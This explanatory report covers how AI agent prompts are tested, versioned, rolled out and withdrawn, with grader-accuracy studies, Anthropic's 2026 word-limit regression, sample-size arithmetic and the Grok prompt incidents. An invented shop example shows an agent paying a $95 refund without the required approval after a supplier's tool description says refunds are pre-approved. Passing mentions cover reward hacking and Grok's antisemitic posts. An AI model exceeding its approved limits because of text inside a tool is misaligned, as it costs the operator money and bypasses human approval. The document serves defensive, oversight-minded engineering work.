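A model grader has its own prompt, so it can fail in the same ways as the agent it grades. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool designed to address this problem. A model suggests criteria, and the user edits them. The model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as code or grader prompts. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

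The researchers tested EvalGen with 16 marked outputs for each of two tasks. On the first, extracting information from medical calls, its checks caught a third of the 27 bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. On the second, writing product descriptions, they caught 73% of the 49 bad outputs but wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. A fully automatic method did no better on the first task and caught 49% of the bad outputs on the second. GPT-4 wrote these checks, so current models may write better ones.

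Shankar and colleagues also watched nine practitioners use the tool. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, and some went back to revise earlier grades. The researchers call this "criteria drift". The shop's owner might realise only after reading 20 replies that she objects to the agent promising a decision by tomorrow. If she adds that criterion, she has to grade the replies from both versions again.

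More recent graders agree with people more often. *ShellBench* (2026), a set of 100 everyday agent tasks, uses GPT-6.1 Sol to grade 90 of them. People judged a sample of the cases the model had graded, without seeing its verdicts, and reached a consensus on 278 of them.

| | People passed it | People failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader passed it | 186 | 12 |
| Model grader failed it | 16 | 64 |

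The grader agreed with people 89.9% of the time, but it passed 12 of the 76 results that people failed. On safety criteria, it passed 3 of the 13 that people failed. The researchers chose the sample partly by the grader's verdict, so these error rates may differ in ordinary use.

People sometimes disagree too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on an agent's run 88.4% of the time on average. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that human mistakes also distort estimates of a grader's accuracy.

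*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models' verdicts with human labels on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The models agreed strongly with people on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log.

A grader can also detect a problem without triggering any action. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The release gate, an automatic check that can block a release, flagged none of the 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects. In another batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems.

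In a later set of 220 conversations, the model grader noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these, 114 concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the customer's basket. The grader could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores and was triggered only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. The low detection rate therefore mostly reflects how the company connected its tests, although the researchers sorted the notes by keyword and can't say how many described real defects.

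### Anthropic's word limit

A word limit that was in Claude Code's prompt from 16 to 20 April 2026 shows how a harmful line can pass serious testing. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. Staff began adjusting Claude Code for the model a few weeks before its release. They limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless "the task requires more detail".

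Anthropic released the prompt line with Opus 4.7 after weeks of tests that found no problems. Staff had written it because of how Opus 4.7 tended to behave, but it also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

Anthropic was already investigating complaints about Claude Code's quality. The cause was hard to diagnose because two changes outside the prompt affected different users at different times. One lowered the default reasoning effort, and the other introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The word limit was live for only four days, so it can't explain complaints that began in early March.

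During the investigation, staff ran ablations on individual lines with a broader set of evals. One of these evals showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then removed the word limit. Anthropic does not say whether the score fell by 3 percentage points (from 80% to 77%, for example) or by 3% of its value (from 80% to 77.6%). It also doesn't name the eval or give the number of tasks.

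The later tests show that an eval could detect the harm, but staff ran them while looking for the cause of a problem that users had already reported. Before the release, the evals had found no problems, so staff had little reason to keep adding more.

Anthropic promised several new controls:

- a broad set of evals for each affected model whenever the system prompt changes
- continued ablations to measure the effect of each line
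- new tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit
- guidance for its developers to apply a model-specific change only to the model it targets
- longer trial periods, more evals and gradual rollouts for changes that could make the agent less capable
- more staff using the same version of Claude Code as the public
- improvements to its internal code review tool

Anthropic does not appear to have published results showing whether these controls have caught a later regression. It made a much larger change in July 2026. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 and found "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

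This result suggests that much of the old prompt did little for those models' coding. It doesn't show whether their conduct changed, because Anthropic had introduced some of its strongest rules to prevent rare disasters such as deleting files. Anthropic argues that newer models have better judgement and no longer need many of these rules. If that is wrong, a test of coding quality might not reveal it.

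The Reddit claim that the word limit survived its removal also looks weaker because the phrases InfoQ quotes from the user, such as "short and concise", do not come from the limit and may belong to older instructions. On 2 April, two weeks before Anthropic released the limit, roman01la (2026), in *Claude Code Prompt Patcher*, counted 15 to 20 places with instructions to be minimal in Claude Code's prompts. The user may therefore have seen other instructions to be brief after Anthropic had removed the limit. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the prompt before and after the change.

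### How many tasks does it take to detect a small drop?

An eval can contain the right tasks and still miss a small drop, because chance accounts for some of the difference between two scores. Suppose the old prompt succeeds on 80% of tasks and the new one on 77%. The tester uses the conventional 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

If each version runs once on its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks each one needs is:

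n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The first bracket combines the values for the significance level (1.96) and the power (0.84). The second measures how much individual results vary, using each version's success rate times its failure rate. The last term is the drop squared, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks. If Anthropic's 3% was a relative fall from 80%, the drop would be 2.4 percentage points and each version would need about 4,500 tasks.

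Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number. Many tasks are easy or hard for both versions, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty. Only the tasks on which the versions get different results help show which one is better. If d is the share of such tasks, the formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.03²) ÷ 0.03²

| Tasks with different results | Tasks needed | Runs across both versions |
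|---|---|---|
| 34%, as expected if the results were unrelated | 2,900 | 5,900 |
| 20% | 1,700 | 3,500 |
| 10% | 860 | 1,700 |
| 5% | 430 | 860 |

If the old and new prompts have different outcomes on 10% of tasks, for example, a three-point drop means that only the old prompt succeeds on 6.5% of all tasks and only the new one on 3.5%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions in a paired example with different assumptions.

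Repeating tasks also helps, because it averages out the model's inconsistency. In another of Miller's examples, answering each of 198 questions ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But repeats can't replace new tasks. The shop owner's 200 runs came from 40 tasks, and if those tasks are unusual, running them again won't correct for that.

Treating related results as independent makes an eval look more precise than it is. When Miller accounted for related questions in one reading test, the standard error, a measure of uncertainty in the score, tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found the standard errors in typical language model evals to be 40% to 60% too small.

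Grading errors make a small drop harder to see. Suppose a model grader passes 95% of good results and fails 80% of bad ones. With a true success rate of 80%, it would report:

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80

The two kinds of error happen to cancel out when the true rate is 80%, so the reported score is correct. But if the true rate falls to 77%, the grader reports 77.75%, so a fall of 3 points looks like one of 2.25. An unpaired test would then need about 5,200 tasks per version to detect it, instead of 2,900. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct a score by estimating both error rates from a sample that people have also graded. The corrected score is unbiased but still uncertain.

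Running more evals makes a false alarm more likely. If Anthropic ran 20 independent evals on a harmless change, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant difference (1 − 0.95²⁰). A drop on one eval is therefore weak evidence by itself. This drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although both models may have attempted the same tasks.

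With 50 tasks per version, an unpaired test gives the shop an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to about 55%, which is enough to catch a badly written line. Rare harm is harder to detect. If the agent sends one customer's address to another in one conversation out of every 1,000, 200 runs have only an 18% chance of showing it. The shop would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. For harm like this, blocking the agent's access to other customers' records is more practical than testing the prompt.

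### Lines that matter only in combination

Single-line ablation can miss the effect of two lines together. Suppose the shop's system prompt and context file both tell the agent to ask staff before refunding more than $50. The owner removes each line in turn and gets these invented results:

| Prompt | Large refunds sent to staff |
|---|---|
| Both lines | 97% |
| Without the first | 96% |
| Without the second | 96% |
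| Without either | 70% |

Each line looks useless because the other still has the same effect. If the owner deleted both on that evidence, the agent would pay many more large refunds without approval. Tests can miss harmful lines in the same way. If two lines each make the agent too brief, removing just one may change nothing.

Anthropic attributes the harm in the April case to the word limit "in combination with other prompt changes", which it does not name. By roman01la's count, the prompt already had many instructions to be brief when the limit was added. A test that removed only the limit would show its added effect, but not how much harm the rest of the prompt was doing.

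A prompt with 100 lines has 4,950 pairs of lines and 161,700 groups of three. Testing the removal of each line on its own takes 101 versions, including the full prompt, or about 87,000 runs at 860 tasks per version. Testing the removal of every pair as well brings the total to 5,051 versions and 4.3 million runs. In experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, Claude Code's tasks cost $1.15 each without a context file. At that price, the bill would rise from about $100,000 to $5 million. Even 860 tasks per version might be too few, because measuring an interaction between two lines means comparing four scores instead of two.

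A tester can reduce the work by checking only pairs of lines that concern the same subject, or by removing a whole block at once. If the scores stay the same after she removes a block, one test has covered all its lines, unless a helpful line and a harmful one cancelled each other out. Anthropic's removal of most of Claude Code's prompt was a large test of this kind.

A vendor such as Anthropic can't test a prompt change with every customer's context files, skills and tool descriptions, so a line that is harmless in the vendor's tests might conflict with an instruction in a customer's files. Customers have to test for such conflicts themselves.

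### Retesting when the model changes

A prompt that passed its tests with one model may fail with the next. Anthropic's instruction against reward hacking, for example, worked much better in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. Operators can't always avoid switching models, because vendors withdraw old ones. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen products that has to move to new models about every 12 months.

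Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, measured the effect of changing models at their own company, Tursio, whose software turns business questions into database queries. The same prompts passed all of Tursio's tests with GPT-4-32k, 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview and 98% with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less. For instance, when a question asked how something had changed "over time", it left out the command to sort the results.

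The team rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. This is good evidence that rewriting a prompt can fix failures caused by a new model, but the figures probably exaggerate both the initial drop in scores and the recovery. Tursio had refined the old prompts until they passed every test with the old model, so almost any other model would have done worse at first. The team also knew which tests had failed when it rewrote the prompts, so a perfect score afterwards is unsurprising. Tripathi and colleagues recognised that their tests were too narrow and wrote another 110 questions based on real use.

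A fair trial of a new model should run it with both the old prompt and an adapted one. With the old prompt alone, a better model can look worse because the wording suits the old model.

Vendors now advise operators to expect to rewrite some prompts. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's April guide to GPT-5.5, which calls the model "not a drop-in replacement" for earlier ones. The guide recommends starting with the shortest prompt that still does the job, then adjusting it against representative examples. In July, Anthropic similarly suggested simplifying system prompts, skills and context files, and offered a Claude Code command that helps do this.

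OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6 Astra shows why such advice needs testing too. OpenAI says Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification. For operators who want the model to act more independently, OpenAI suggests a prompt that tells it to "bias towards action" and finish the user's task. If the shop's owner copied that text, she would add another instruction that competes with her rule about asking staff. OpenAI calls its suggested prompts a starting point and tells developers to evaluate them with the model they choose.

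Starting afresh is also risky, because an old line may prevent a rare failure that no task covers. Or the line may only address a fault that the new model no longer has. Before deleting a line, the owner should find out why someone added it and write a task that tests for that problem. She can then delete the line and see whether the new model still passes.

Once an eval exists, repeating it can be quick. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes an eval at Descript, a video-editing company, that is built from real user projects and measures quality, cost and speed in under six hours for each model change.

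An operator also has to watch for changes in the grader's own model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive models that judge whether search results are relevant. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with the 3.5 version improved overall accuracy, but the newer model got 5.7% of cases wrong that the older one had got right. The figure was 2.3% when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash. Errors on that scale could hide a three-point change in the agent or be mistaken for one.

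Using one grader for both versions avoids much of this problem. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, a different grader raised scores by 4 to 15 points but did not reverse any significant comparison. If the shop's owner has to change her grader, she should regrade the saved transcripts from the old prompt with the new grader, rather than compare its scores with the old grader's.

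## How are prompts versioned, released and withdrawn?

Suppose the kitchenware shop's owner rewords her new line so that the agent no longer refers small refunds to staff, and the new prompt passes her tests. Before she releases it, she needs a way to tell later which customers it affected and a way to withdraw it. Both depend on keeping versions, which for an agent takes more than saving old copies of a text file.

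### What a version has to record

A version record should let someone rebuild the input the model received. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) show that the system prompt may be only a small part of that input. They ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents, each in a clean environment with the same one-line request, and used a local server to intercept what each release sent to its model. In the latest Claude Code release they captured, the system prompt made up 13% of the opening request to the model and tool definitions made up 77%.

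The harness version matters because the vendor's instructions change with it. Claude Code's rule on code comments changed five times. One version banned comments unless the user asked for them, while recent releases instruct the model to match the number of comments already in the code. Even if a team kept its own prompt and model fixed, the model would still have received different instructions. Paixão and colleagues didn't measure how these changes affected behaviour, but they cite a study of 35 Qwen Code releases in which the tokens used per task rose by about 70% while the model stayed the same.

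The shop's record for its new release might look like this (the details are invented).

| Item | Release 15, 4 May |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Full text, including the reworded line about the $50 limit |
| Context file | Full text, with the source of the paragraph copied from the apology skill |
| Tool descriptions | Full text of all four, as received that day |
| Memory file | Copy made that day |
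| Model | Exact dated identifier |
| Settings | Medium reasoning effort, maximum reply length, permission to use each tool |
| Harness | Vendor's version 3.8.2 |
| Hash of the standing text | 41c9… |
| Reason for the change | Supplier's tool description contradicted the $50 limit |
| Test results | 96 of 100 large refunds and 95 of 100 small ones handled correctly |
| Approved by | Owner |
| Release to restore if this one fails | 14 |

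The owner should write down the actual model and settings rather than "latest" or "default", because a provider can change what those words refer to. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort.

A hash of the whole assembled prompt would differ for every customer and every day. Paixão and colleagues had a similar problem with dates, temporary folders and version numbers, so they replaced five such values with placeholders before comparing releases. With the placeholders in place, only 29% of updates changed an instruction or a tool. The owner could keep one hash of the complete text for each call and another of the standing text, with the date and similar details masked. She also has to save the text itself, because nobody can reconstruct it from a hash.

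Even this record can't include text that the provider adds on its own servers. A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so reproducing an agent's behaviour means running the saved input repeatedly and getting similar results, not identical replies.

### Tracing a bad refund

On 12 May, the agent refunds $95 for a set of pans without asking anyone. The owner hasn't yet moved the limit into the payment software, so nothing else stopped the payment. She investigates in five steps:

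1. Find the call: The log shows that the agent was running release 15, and that the standing text had the hash b70e….
2. Compare the hashes: The record for release 15 has 41c9…, so the text has changed since she approved it.
3. Compare the texts: Her own files are the same, but the supplier has added "Refunds up to $100 are pre-approved" to its tool description.
4. Test the difference: She runs the customer's request 20 times with each description, using a test account. The agent pays without approval seven times with the new description and never with the old one.
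5. Withdraw the text: She can't edit the supplier's description, so she disconnects the refund tool until she has put the limit into the payment software.

The fourth step is necessary because a change made before a failure may be unrelated to it. Without the saved tool descriptions, she would probably have blamed the line she had just written. If the hashes had matched, she would have looked next at the model, the settings and the text that arrived during the conversation.

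The edit history of a prompt file can miss changes to the instructions a model receives. Paixão and colleagues point out that a programmer can replace those instructions by editing one line of code to send the model a different prompt file, without changing either file. To trace such changes in the four open-source agents, they had an AI agent explore the code and name the commits responsible. Reviewers checked 798 of the links it made between changes and their sources, and found 795 correct. These links show which edit changed the text, but finding out whether the text caused a failure still takes a test like the owner's.

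### Do developers record their reasons?

Developers can easily leave out the reason for a prompt change, which is then hard to recover. *Prompting in the Wild*, by Tafreshipour, Imani and colleagues, examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public code repositories up to August 2024. Of 931 commit messages, 204 (21.9%) mentioned a prompt change, but 142 of those were as general as "Update prompts". Only 62, or about 7% of all the messages, gave any detail. The 21.9% is often cited as the share of prompt changes that developers documented, but it is a share of commit messages.

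The study also used a language model to look for changes that had introduced contradictions. The model flagged 205 changes, and two researchers confirmed 15. In one, a developer reduced the chunk size in a code-writing instruction from 400 lines to 150, but left "Generate the next 400 lines" at the end of the prompt. In another, the prompt included both an instruction to avoid short chapters and "Keep it short!"

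Fifteen is a minimum, because the researchers reviewed only what the model had flagged. It is about 1% of the changes, so there is little reason to think that most edits broke a prompt. But the prompts in the dataset were often fragments, and a contradiction between two fragments would be hard to find.

The researchers then tried to check whether documented changes had worked. They found 101 projects to examine but could run only seven, since most lacked suitable tests or example inputs. The model's response changed as the developer intended in four projects, stayed the same in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often prompt changes succeed, and the more useful finding may be that the other 94 projects could not practically be checked.

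These results come from an earlier period and cover only popular public Python repositories. A language model picked out the commit messages that mentioned prompts, so any change whose message it overlooked counted as undocumented. The researchers also didn't count explanations that developers gave elsewhere, such as in discussions with colleagues.

Paixão and colleagues did include those discussions in their study of releases up to August 2026. They grouped the changes into 496 units, mostly pull requests, which are proposed edits that colleagues can discuss before accepting. Developers gave some reason in 90% of the units. In 48%, they explained why the instructions had changed. In the other 42%, they explained only the accompanying software change, such as a new feature. The higher figures don't show that documentation has improved since 2024, because the later study searched more sources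 and covered a few large, professionally maintained products.

Changes that developers discuss seem to be better documented. Developers gave no reason for 38% of the changes made outside a pull request, compared with 7% of those made through one. Part of that gap could arise because a pull request has more places to write an explanation, or because developers skip pull requests for trivial edits.

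Safety was the stated reason in only 13 units, including just two of the 24 that gave a reason for changing rules about permissions or risky operations. A later maintainer who wants to shorten the prompt may therefore be unable to tell whether a rule prevents serious damage or works around a fault in an old model. For that reason, Paixão and colleagues suggest linking each change to the behaviour it should produce, the models it applies to and the tests that check it.

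Research on skills shows how much there is to record. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) collected 84,200 skills and 750,898 commits from GitHub, and found that developers mostly changed the instructions, often to make a skill work better or to make it easier for an agent to find. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) linked 3,709 skills in people's own projects to skills in a public collection. It also found that updates to 444 skill files added much more than they removed. Anyone who adapts a public skill should note where it came from, because a local copy may not receive the publisher's later corrections.

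### Code repository or prompt registry

Developers can keep prompts in the same repository as the program's code, or in a prompt registry, a separate service that the program fetches prompts from while it runs. A registry usually holds an organisation's own prompts, unlike public collections of skills such as ClawHub. The table describes common arrangements, and individual products differ.

| | Code repository | Prompt registry |
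|---|---|---|
| Who can edit | People with access to the code, usually programmers | Anyone with editing rights, which may include customer service staff |
| Who approves | A colleague, if the project requires review | Depends on the settings; one person may be able to edit and release alone |
| Time to go live | With the next software release, in minutes or days | Often within minutes, when the program next fetches the prompt |
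| How to undo a change | Reverse the edit and release the software again | Move the "live" label back to an earlier version |

A registry suits an organisation whose subject experts aren't programmers. The shop's customer service manager knows more about refunds than the person who maintains its website, and with a registry she could correct a misleading sentence in the prompt during a busy weekend. But a bad edit can also reach every customer before anyone else has read it.

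A registry can also separate a prompt from the code it depends on. Suppose the manager adds a line telling the agent to ask staff through a new messaging tool, but the programmer won't release that tool until Monday. Until then, the agent would have an instruction it couldn't follow. If the prompt and the code are in the same repository, the team can release the line and the tool together.

This risk is probably common, because prompts often change along with software. Paixão and colleagues found 127 units where the stated reasons for the change included a new capability, and in 114 of those the explanation covered only the code. Tafreshipour and colleagues also found that most prompt changes came with new features, though they sorted commits with a method that was only 51% accurate in earlier work.

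No published study appears to compare failure rates under the two arrangements. Who can change a prompt may matter more than where it is stored. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but someone could still change Grok's live prompt without going through it. An organisation can require a second person's approval in either system, provided nobody can edit the live copy directly.

Neither system automatically covers text from elsewhere. A repository containing the shop's system prompt and context file would have shown no change before the $95 refund. The owner would also have to save copies of the tool descriptions and the memory file, perhaps with a small program that fetches them each night and reports any differences.

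### Staged rollout

Even a well-tested prompt can fail with real customers, so an operator can start with a staged rollout, giving the new version to a small share of customers and increasing the share if the results remain good. Each customer should stay on one version throughout a conversation, and the log should record which one. The operator can then compare customers on the old and new versions over the same period, so that a holiday rush doesn't look like an effect of the prompt.

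A gradual rollout limits the harm done between noticing a problem and fixing it. Suppose a large retailer's agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and a faulty prompt spoils 5% of them. Staff notice the problem after 50 spoiled conversations, then need another day to find the cause and withdraw the prompt, during which it spoils another 500.

| Share of customers on the new prompt | Time until staff notice | Spoiled conversations before withdrawal |
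|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 hours | 550 |
| 10% | 1 day | 100 |
| 2% | 5 days | 60 |

Whatever share of traffic gets the new prompt, 50 conversations go wrong before anyone notices. A smaller release reduces failures only during the extra day, when a full release spoils another 500 conversations and a 2% release spoils 10. Cutting the share from 10% to 2% prevents just 40 more failures, and the problem takes five times as long to notice.

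Overlapping changes make these comparisons harder, as Anthropic found with complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026. Releasing one change at a time and attaching the version to each complaint both help.

The kitchenware shop has too few customers for a gradual rollout to work well. It gets 1,000 requests a year for more than $50, so a 10% rollout would include about two a week. The owner could instead have the new prompt draft a decision on every request for two weeks, while the old prompt or a member of staff still makes the actual decision. She could then read every case in which the two differ, without losing money on a bad draft.

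### Rollback and ownership

A rollback puts an earlier version back into service. Paixão and colleagues recorded a quick reversal in Claude Code. Release 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with one tool for finding other tools, which cut the opening request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release restored the definitions a day later. Claude Code's development history is private, so the researchers couldn't determine why. Anthropic may have found a fault or planned a short trial.

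Restoring the system prompt doesn't undo what the agent did under the faulty version. The shop can't easily recover a refund, and the agent may have saved a memory note, such as "Refunds under $100 don't need approval", that could keep the problem going. The owner should therefore restore or check the memory file too, and restart any conversation that still contains the faulty instructions.

Restoring an old version can be dangerous. The July 2025 Grok failure began when a code update brought back instructions that xAI had stopped using. An old prompt may also refer to tools that no longer exist or depend on a model that the provider has withdrawn. The operator should restore a release recently tested with the current model and tools, which may not be the last one that worked.

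Somebody also needs the authority to order a rollback. Under named ownership, a particular person answers for each part of the prompt, knows why it is there and can withdraw it. In the shop, the owner might be responsible for the refund limit and the customer service manager for tone. The supplier's tool description also needs a named person responsible for it, even though nobody at the shop wrote it. Otherwise, several people could receive the nightly report of a change and each assume that another will read it.

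The person who owns a text should not be the only one who approves changes to it. The xAI employee who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 did so without asking anyone to confirm the change. Emergency withdrawals can follow a looser rule. The shop could let any member of staff switch the agent off or restore the last approved release, but require two people to approve new wording.

### Published prompts as a check

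Publishing a prompt lets people outside the company look for mistakes and watch for changes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a non-profit's comparison of eight AI companies, found in November 2025 that only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts for their main chatbots.

xAI started after the May 2025 incident, when it put Grok's prompts in a public repository and promised to keep them up to date. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* used the release to argue for publishing system prompts more widely. Two months later, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts partly on a line about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this text did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Outsiders who had read every published version would therefore have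 missed it.

xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison suggested publishing new prompts automatically when they go live. That would prevent forgotten updates. In this case, however, the old lines had come back through a change to the code, so the automatic copy would have had to contain the assembled prompt rather than the files used to build it.

The repository did help outsiders follow a prompt change later that month. Grok 4 had been searching the web for its own surname and for Elon Musk's opinions, and Fortune (2025) reports that xAI changed the prompts and shared the details on GitHub. Willison (2025) could quote the new instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, and he saw that xAI later added three words to it.

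xAI may not have kept its promise since then. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute described the releases as regular. But at the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks code repositories, listed the last change as six months old. The page also describes the repository as "actively updated", so its description may be out of date. Unless Grok's prompts stayed the same for half a year, the published copy no longer matched the prompts in use. xAI did publish the code for its coding agent, Grok Build, in July 2026, including the main prompt and the one for subagents. According to Willison, the code was published in a single commit, so readers could see the prompts but not how they had changed.

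Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has committed to logging changes. These prompts don't apply to operators who connect to Claude through the API, and they leave out the tool descriptions.

Whether outsiders can check a published prompt depends on where the company assembles it. Claude Code and Codex run on the user's machine, so anyone with a proxy can capture what they send, but not what the provider adds afterwards. Claude's website and Grok on X assemble their prompts on the company's servers. Outsiders can ask the chatbot to print its instructions, but its answer is weak evidence. When a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy was refusing to reveal its prompt, Willison first thought the restriction was deliberate. He then added that a display fault might be hiding the text, and that any prompt it did print might be the ordinary Grok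 4's, found through a web search.

A company could publish a hash of the prompt behind each answer, but outsiders would have to trust that the company had computed it from the real text. An independent auditor with access to the servers could check the hash against the prompt in use at unannounced times. Nobody appears to have published such an audit for a major chatbot. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model. That would give regulators a copy to compare with the prompt in use, but the copy won't show later changes.

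Publishing a prompt is useful even without proof that it is the one in use, as it was when users caught the instruction about Musk and Trump in February 2025. It also commits the company to a specific text, which makes a later discrepancy easier to challenge.

### Does versioning reduce failures?

No published study appears to show that projects with better records of prompt changes have fewer failures or fix them sooner. Tafreshipour et al. and Paixão et al. describe how prompts change but don't test this. In *The Prompt Triangle*, Chakraborty and Steghöfer (2026) plan an experiment with 30 developers on how prompts evolve and whether that predicts the quality of the resulting code. The experiment has no results yet, and it concerns the requests developers type to coding assistants rather than an agent's standing instructions.

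The main argument for versioning is therefore that it lets operators date changes to a prompt, restore earlier text and test whether an agent behaved differently under it. The person who ran MJ Rathbun couldn't say when the most combative lines had entered its instruction file, which a dated history would have shown. Storing a few pages of text also costs almost nothing.

A version record is less likely to prevent the first failure, because a harmful line can be perfectly documented. Anthropic presumably knew when it had added the word limit to Claude Code, but it needed broader tests to discover the harm. To test the effect of records fairly, a company with many agents could introduce full version records for a randomly chosen half, then compare how long each half takes to get from the first complaint to the cause, and from the cause to withdrawal.
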